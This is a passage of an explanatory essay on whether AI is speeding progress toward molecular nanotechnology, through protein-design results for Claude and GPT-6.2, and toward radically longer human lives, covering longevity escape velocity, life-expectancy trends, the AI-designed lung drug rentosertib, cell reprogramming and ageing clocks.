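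In November 2026, OpenAI gave a general-purpose model more of the design work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* explains that GPT-6.2 created the protein shapes using only reasoning and code, without a specialised shape generator. A specialised model still supplied the sequences for these shapes, and others helped choose which designs to test. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs bound their targets. Eighteen of these bound the same target, and only one bound the hardest target. In a separate test, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences for three new shapes.

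| Designs | Tested | Bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition, RBX1 | 245 | 9 | 4% |
| Claude with specialised programs, RBX1 | 90 | 28 | 31% |
| Claude with specialised programs, all 15 targets | 1,320 | 354 | 27% |
| GPT-6.2 shapes with specialised sequences, five targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 sequences for three new shapes | 107 | 14 | 13% |

The two RBX1 results are the fairest comparison because they share a target. Comparing Claude's 27% with GPT-6.2's 11% is much less useful, because the targets, the selection of designs and the definition of binding all differed. OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier study using RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported a higher rate than OpenAI did.

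UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. One result suggests that GPT-6.2 did more than reproduce them. It proposed two sequences for the same new shape, and both showed signs of binding even though they differed at 44 positions.

General-purpose models are also more flexible. Researchers can move from one kind of protein problem to another by changing the prompt, while a specialised model would often need new software or more training. This flexibility could be very useful for designing molecular machines, whose parts have to do many different things.

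### From sticking to moving

A binder only has to fit its target and stay there. Kasanmascheff points out in *OpenAI* that it may do so without changing what the target does. A machine part would have to move between several shapes, let go at the right moment, draw on an energy supply and work with other parts over and over.

Kinesin, a natural protein, carries cargo inside cells. It takes up to 200 steps a second along a fibre, holding on with one "foot" while it moves the other. Anyone designing such a protein from scratch would have to get each position right, as well as the movements between them.

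Suppose a machine needs ten new parts and each design has a 27% chance of working. The chance that all ten work at the first attempt is about 1 in 500,000. If engineers could test the parts separately, trying 30 designs for each part would almost certainly give them a full working set after 300 tests. Separate testing is much harder when the parts are useful only in combination.

Even a working protein machine would be soft, because the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. So protein machines might be more useful for making the first stiff parts than for serving as the finished factory.

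### Would stiff parts be easier to design?

Stiff, regular parts would probably be easier for software to design than proteins. The computer scientist Szabo (1994) argued in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing* that building with diamond-like parts involves fewer possibilities than building with the variety of molecules found in a living cell. People could therefore specify the design problem fairly simply and leave most of the complexity to a computer. Given fast and accurate simulations, a program could repeatedly vary the best designs and keep the improvements until it reached machines too complex for any human team to design. This fits Drexler's expectations for automated engineering.

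But such a narrow set of possibilities may not contain a machine that can copy itself. Szabo suggested that perhaps no arrangement of, say, 10 million carbon atoms could copy itself in practice. A machine that made 99% of its own parts might need extra machinery to make the last 1%, and that machinery would have parts of its own. Szabo expected design software to become good enough that this would be the main problem with self-copying machines, rather than a lack of design skill.

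If so, better AI would find a solution sooner only if one exists. A factory could avoid the problem by getting the parts that are hardest to make from elsewhere, but then it could grow only as fast as people supplied them.

### Through biology to nanotechnology

Some people think a superintelligence could get past all these obstacles quickly by starting with living cells. If Anyone Builds It's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the fullest case:

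1. Ribosomes already work as general-purpose factories, because they can build an enormous range of proteins from coded instructions.
2. Proteins can make things that are not protein, such as bone and wood.
3. A superintelligence could therefore design proteins that build small, precise tools from stronger materials.
4. Those tools could build better tools, and eventually machines like Drexler's.

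Evolution would probably not have found this route even if it is fairly easy, because an incomplete molecular arm would not help an organism. The lack of such machines in nature is therefore weak evidence against their feasibility. The supplement describes the engineering as "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and testing as unlikely to take very long.

The prediction about testing is the most doubtful part. About three-quarters of Claude's designs failed to bind, which is a relatively simple task, so today's AI cannot replace experiments with thought. But protein designers now test a few dozen designs instead of tens of thousands, and a superintelligence might get most designs right the first time.

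Even an AI that could think instantly would have to make each generation of tools before using them to build the next. If the route from proteins to a stiff assembler took 20 generations, and each needed a month of making and testing, the process would take 20 months. That would be very fast by historical standards, but slow enough for people to notice and respond if the work were not secret.

Ribosomes are also better evidence for the earlier steps than for the later ones. They prove that soft molecular factories can work in water, and bone and wood show that proteins can produce harder materials. But no organism contains a diamond-like machine that places atoms one by one, so the case for the later steps depends on Drexler's calculations and a few early experiments.

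Drexler and Jones disagreed about why progress had been slow. Drexler blamed a lack of agreement about whether the technology was feasible and how to develop it. Good analysis by AI might help to settle those questions. Jones thought the science was difficult.

Very few people have worked on the problem directly. The Foresight Institute, one of the few organisations promoting molecular manufacturing, had revenue of about $814,000 in 2013, while the American government's 2015 budget provided more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology in the broad sense. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. Some of the delay may therefore be due to a lack of money, which people could fix without a superintelligence.

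## Is AI bringing radically longer lives closer?

AI is bringing treatments for some diseases of old age closer, and it may shorten the search for drugs that slow ageing. But nobody has yet shown that any drug slows ageing in people. In most of the longest-lived countries, life expectancy was rising more slowly by the 2010s than in the 1990s.

Claims about longer life often mix up three goals:

- Treating one disease removes one cause of death, but the patient keeps ageing and soon faces others.
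- Slowing ageing would delay most diseases of old age together.
- Reaching longevity escape velocity would mean improving medicine so quickly that people's remaining life expectancy stopped shrinking as they got older.

In Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, S. Jay Olshansky, who studies longevity at the University of Illinois Chicago, compared treating diseases one at a time to a game of Whac-a-Mole. The longer people live, the more diseases appear and the faster they come. AI has so far contributed mainly to treating single diseases, but most predictions about radical life extension depend on the other two goals.

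### How fast death rates would have to fall

The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey pointed out in *Escape Velocity* (2004) that at the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine cut the death rate at every age by about 10% a year, a person's risk would stay about the same as they grew older. Forecasters usually discussed falls of about 2% a year.

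Suppose a person has a 2% chance of dying at age 70. The table gives the chance of dying during later years of life.

| Age | No medical progress | Death rates fall 2% a year | Death rates fall 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 80 | 5% | 4% | 1.8% |
| 90 | 13% | 9% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 35% | 19% | 1.5% |

The same reasoning gives a rough rule for life expectancy:

years gained per calendar year ≈ yearly fall in death rates ÷ 10%

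A fall of 2.5% a year therefore adds about three months to life expectancy each year. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that women's life expectancy rose at the same pace for 160 years in whichever country had the highest. Escape velocity would need about four times that pace.

It would also need that pace among old people, for whom progress has been slowest. According to Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That's Good* (2026), people aged 100 could expect to live another 1.1 years in 1950 and another 1.5 years in 2023, a gain of about two days per calendar year.

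De Grey argued that nobody needs to cure ageing in one step. A treatment that lengthened healthy life by 30% would give its first users about 20 more years, and researchers could use that time to develop a better treatment.

### The slowdown in the longest-lived countries

In 2024, Olshansky and colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, along with Hong Kong and the United States. They checked whether life expectancy was still rising by about three years per decade, as it had for most of the twentieth century. Olshansky calls that pace "radical life extension", but writing about the singularity usually uses the phrase for much larger gains.

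Growth in life expectancy had slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says* reports that the average gain fell from about 2.5 years per decade in 1990 to 1.5 in the 2010s. Even in Hong Kong, Olshansky's group expected only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

The group also calculated that life expectancy would rise by at most a year and a half if nobody died before 50, so nearly all future gains have to come from older people living longer. They also found that if the old pace of improvement had continued, about one in five Japanese women would live past 120 and 6% would reach 150, a result Olshansky hoped readers would find ridiculous.

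The main reply is that averages hide gains in the places where people live longest. Vinicius and Migliano, in *Human life expectancies are still rising*, argue that the optimistic forecasts were always about the highest national life expectancy in the world each year, and find that this record is still rising in a straight line. Bonnet and colleagues looked for leading regions within countries, using data from 450 regions of Western Europe. The table shows how many days life expectancy rose per year.

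| Regions | Men, 1990s | Men, 2010s | Women, 1990s | Women, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest life expectancy (top tenth) | 90 | 77 | 60 | 44 |
| Average | 101 | 65 | 72 | 40 |
| Lowest life expectancy (bottom tenth) | 129 | 59 | 94 | 39 |

Bonnet and colleagues conclude that human lifespans can still increase, because gains in life expectancy slowed much less in the leading regions than in the others. That conclusion is reasonable for men, but women's gains in the leading regions slowed by about a quarter. In the weaker regions, the main problem was deaths between ages 55 and 74, many of which better public health could presumably prevent.

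Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, followed people by year of birth instead. In the best-performing countries, life expectancy rose by about 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. Using six methods, they forecast a gain of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for people born between 1939 and 2000. More than half of the slowdown came from children under five, because so few of them now die. In Switzerland, people over 60 accounted for only 5% of it.

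Medicine never added years to old age very quickly, but large gains among children hid this for a long time. The slowdown therefore does not show that medicine has become much worse at helping old people.

Both sides are arguing about life expectancy gains of a few months a year, while escape velocity requires twelve. But the data come from a period when doctors had no treatment for ageing itself, so they are weak evidence of what such a treatment could do. Olshansky agrees. In UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, he calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and says that research on slowing ageing could break it.

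### Why Kurzweil and Amodei expect much more

Kurzweil expects medicine to reach escape velocity by about 2035 because he thinks AI will search through enormous numbers of possible treatments and simulate the body well enough to replace many slow trials. His estimate that life expectancy now rises by four months a year looks too high. In the leading European regions of the 2010s, it rose by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women, so progress would have to become five to eight times faster to add a year every year.

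Amodei made a less precise forecast in his October 2024 essay. He suggested that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, and that this might double the human lifespan to about 150. He offered several reasons:

- Life expectancy nearly doubled during the twentieth century, so another doubling would continue the trend.
- Some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%.
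- Some turtles live for 200 years, so biology sets no general limit near the human maximum.

The past rise in life expectancy is weak evidence that radically longer lives are coming. Much of the twentieth century's gain came from preventing deaths among the young, and Olshansky's calculation shows that little more can be gained that way. The turtles show that an animal can live a long time, but not that anyone can extend the life of a species that evolved differently to match.

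The rats are better evidence, although the effect may be smaller in people. De Grey thought that long-lived species would gain proportionally less from eating very little, the best-known way to lengthen a rodent's life. He expected people to gain not much more time than shorter-lived animals do. If he was right, drugs that imitate this diet would add little to a human life, and doubling it would require something else, such as repairing existing damage.

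### An AI-designed drug for scarred lungs

The most advanced medicine developed with generative AI is rentosertib, which the company Insilico Medicine is testing as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This disease scars the lungs, mostly in people over 60, and patients live an average of three or four years after diagnosis.

Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, describe how the company found the drug:

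1. Researchers gave an AI system data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and text from papers, trials and grant applications.
2. The system ranked possible targets and put a protein called TNIK at the top. Biologists had linked TNIK to processes that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for this disease.
3. Researchers chose the part of TNIK to block, and a second AI system generated molecules to fit it.
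4. Chemists made the promising ones and tested them. The early versions blocked TNIK well, but they dissolved poorly and the liver would have removed them too quickly, so the team improved the design.
5. Laboratories tested the final molecule in cells, mice and rats, and doctors then gave it to 78 healthy volunteers.

Going from choosing a target to choosing a drug candidate took about 18 months. Other scientists had already worked out TNIK's structure and made molecules that blocked it, so AI had earlier work to build on.

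AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* describes a trial in which 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The 18 patients on the highest single daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, measured as the air they could force out in one breath, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20. The 95% confidence intervals were wide and overlapped (11 to 186 for the drug, −116 to 76 for the placebo). Seven of the 18 patients on that dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo.

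These results justified a larger trial, but they do not establish that the drug works. *Age-related diseases as a testbed for anti-aging therapeutics* reports that ziritaxestat, another new drug for the same disease, reached Phase 3 before its developers stopped the trials. Insilico's own researchers noted in 2025 that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase 2 about as often as other drugs.

Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial began in September 2026. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, it will enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and measure how quickly their lung capacity declines over 52 weeks. The lead investigator told Insilico Medicine (2026) that approval would take three to four years if things went well. The last trial and approval will therefore take at least twice as long as finding the drug, which took about 18 months. If AI had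 found it immediately, patients would have received it only those 18 months sooner.

### Making old cells younger

Reprogramming targets ageing more directly. In 2006, the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka and colleagues found four proteins that can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Fully reverting cells inside a living body would be disastrous, because a nerve cell, for example, would no longer work as one and may become cancerous. Partial reprogramming switches the proteins on only briefly, to restore some of a cell's youthful behaviour without changing what kind of cell it is.

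The News International's *Can aging be reversed?* traces the idea to a 2010 proposal by Prim Singh and Fred Zacouto. In 2016, a group led by Juan Carlos Izpisúa Belmonte switched the proteins on and off in mice with a disease that causes premature ageing, and the mice lived longer. In normally aged mice, the treatment helped damaged muscle and pancreas regenerate.

Ledford (2026) reported in *World-first* that the first person received such a treatment in June 2026. The treatment, ER-100, comes from the Boston company Life Biosciences. Doctors inject one eye with a harmless virus that carries the genes for three of Yamanaka's four proteins. They leave out the fourth, c-MYC, because it is strongly linked to cancer, according to Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*. The genes become active only while the patient takes an antibiotic, so doctors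 can switch them off.

The trial will include about 12 people with glaucoma and six with another disease of the optic nerve. It mainly tests safety, and the researchers will watch for cancer and other side effects for five years. Success would be important evidence that old human cells can recover lost abilities, but only in one small and fairly isolated organ. Treating a whole body would mean delivering the genes safely to many kinds of cells.

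Scientists developed the method behind ER-100 without advanced AI. More recently, researchers have used AI to redesign the proteins involved. In August 2025, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences reported that a language model trained on protein data had proposed new versions of two of them, SOX2 and KLF4. Retro's scientists made the new proteins and tested them in human cells, where the best versions raised signs of reprogramming about 50-fold compared with the natural proteins.

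This is impressive protein design, because many of the successful versions differed from the natural protein at more than a hundred positions. But the experiments measured how well the proteins turned cells into stem cells in a dish. A treatment for ageing has to stop well before cells reach that state, and a more powerful protein could make stopping harder.

### Why proof takes so long

New drugs normally go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, often of healthy people. Phase 2 looks for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group.

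This is manageable for a lung disease that gets measurably worse within a year. It is much harder for ageing, because most healthy 70-year-olds will survive any trial of reasonable length whether or not the drug works. A standard formula gives the number of deaths that researchers need to observe:

deaths needed ≈ 31 ÷ (ln h)²

Here h is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it. The formula assumes two groups of equal size, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

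| Effect of the drug | Roughly equivalent to being | Deaths needed | People needed for a five-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the death rate by 20% | 2 years younger | 630 | 6,000 |
| Cuts the death rate by half | 7 years younger | 65 | 750 |

The last column assumes that participants start with a 2% yearly risk of death, which then rises by 10% a year. The table supports the point in Amodei's essay that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. If AI found much stronger drugs, trials could be much smaller, but they could not be much shorter unless researchers recruited more people.

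A 60-year-old who started a treatment in 2030 would not turn 150 until 2120, so Amodei's forecast can only mean that people might soon have treatments they expect to double the human lifespan. Escape velocity would be easier to recognise, because statisticians could see death rates falling by 10% a year at every age, though they would need to see the fall continue for many years.

### Clocks in place of deaths

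Researchers hope to avoid this wait by measuring something that changes sooner than the death rate. Ageing clocks, many of them built with AI, are programs that estimate a person's biological age or risk of illness and death from measurements such as proteins in the blood. If a drug reliably slowed such a clock, and that reliably led to longer life, a trial could take months.

A recent example is rentosertib, Insilico's AI-designed lung drug. Insilico ran blood samples from 42 patients through six clocks that estimate biological age. According to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*, all six clocks, built independently by different groups, rated patients on the drug as biologically younger than those on placebo.

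Fibrosis and inflammation change the proteins in a patient's blood, so a drug that improves the lungs could lower the clocks' age estimates without slowing ageing anywhere else. The six clocks' agreement does not rule this out, because all six used samples from the same patients. A trial in older people without lung disease would be a better test, but 12 weeks would still be too short to show whether they lived longer.

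Aging clocks also have technical problems. *Toward actionable interventions in human aging (12th ARDD meeting, 2025)* describes a talk by Ryan Smith of the testing company TruDiagnostic, who presented trials in which statins slowed one clock and semaglutide lowered the age given by another in patients with HIV. But Smith also warned of a "reproducibility crisis", because technical differences can change the results.

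To show that a clock can replace deaths as a measure of whether a drug works, researchers need trials in which people took a drug, the clock changed, and some participants later died. This seems to bring back the long wait, but researchers might avoid part of it by testing stored blood from old trials of drugs known to save lives. AI could help find measurements that reliably substitute for deaths. For now, the review *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* recommends that trials also measure frailty, disability and several diseases at once, instead of relying on biological markers alone.

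### Complexity, time or regulation?

When the goal is to treat a single disease, the main obstacle is increasingly the clinical trial. AI helped produce the drug rentosertib in 18 months, and faster design would do little to shorten the years of testing that remain.

Biological complexity is the first obstacle to slowing ageing, because researchers still disagree about what ageing is. David Sinclair, a co-founder of Life Biosciences, thinks ageing is mainly cells losing the instructions that tell them which genes to use. De Grey listed seven kinds of damage that would each need repair. If Sinclair is right, one kind of treatment might help a great deal, whereas de Grey's view implies developing at least seven and making them work together. AI could help by finding patterns in more data than any biologist can read, but researchers will need experiments to settle the disagreement.

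Regulation adds to the delay, but less than people sometimes suggest. Rentosertib still needs three to four years, of which each patient's treatment takes one. Faster recruitment and quicker official decisions could shorten the rest. Regulators usually approve drugs for particular diseases, which is one reason companies test ageing treatments on scarred lungs and damaged eyes.

Safety standards will be harder to relax for drugs that treat ageing than for drugs that treat fatal diseases. A patient with a few years to live may reasonably accept a risk of liver damage, but a healthy 50-year-old who might take a drug for decades has much more to lose. Rare side effects also show up only when many people take a drug for a long time.

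Long trials would delay escape velocity but not necessarily prevent it. Suppose every treatment takes ten years to develop and adds one year of life. If companies developed treatments one after another, people would gain only a tenth of a year of life per year. If companies instead started developing a new one every year, then after the first decade one would arrive each year, and people would gain a full year of life annually.

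A series of treatments can lead to longevity escape velocity only if their benefits add up. Ten drugs that act on the same process might together do little more than one. Drugs can also interfere with each other, and ten drugs form 45 pairs that doctors might need to check. AI would be especially valuable for developing treatments, because escape velocity requires a continuous supply of different ones, and human researchers have not yet produced one that provably slows ageing.

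### Could ageing yield without advanced AI?

Some progress can happen without AI. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts how biologists nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm by silencing a single gene. Biologists also discovered cell reprogramming with ordinary laboratory methods. Doctors are now testing older drugs against ageing. *Functional Features of Senescent Cells and Implications for Therapy* lists a trial in which rapamycin improved ageing skin, and another in which two drugs together reduced markers of worn-out cells in patients with diabetic kidney disease.

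A lucky result from this work could slow human ageing before AI makes much difference, so the strict claim that longer lives are impossible without the first stage is probably false. But results in animals have been a poor guide to dates. In 2004, de Grey thought that with about $100 million a year, researchers could probably treble the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years, but nobody had done so by 2014. For people, he expected the wait to be at least 25 years and possibly a hundred.

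The weaker causal claim is more plausible. Smart's point that biology is slow and complex applies to human researchers as much as to machines. Drug research also became steadily less productive for decades despite better computers. AI has already sped up the early steps of drug research. If it also finds drugs with large effects, and measurements that reliably predict their benefits, a treatment that slows ageing could arrive decades sooner.
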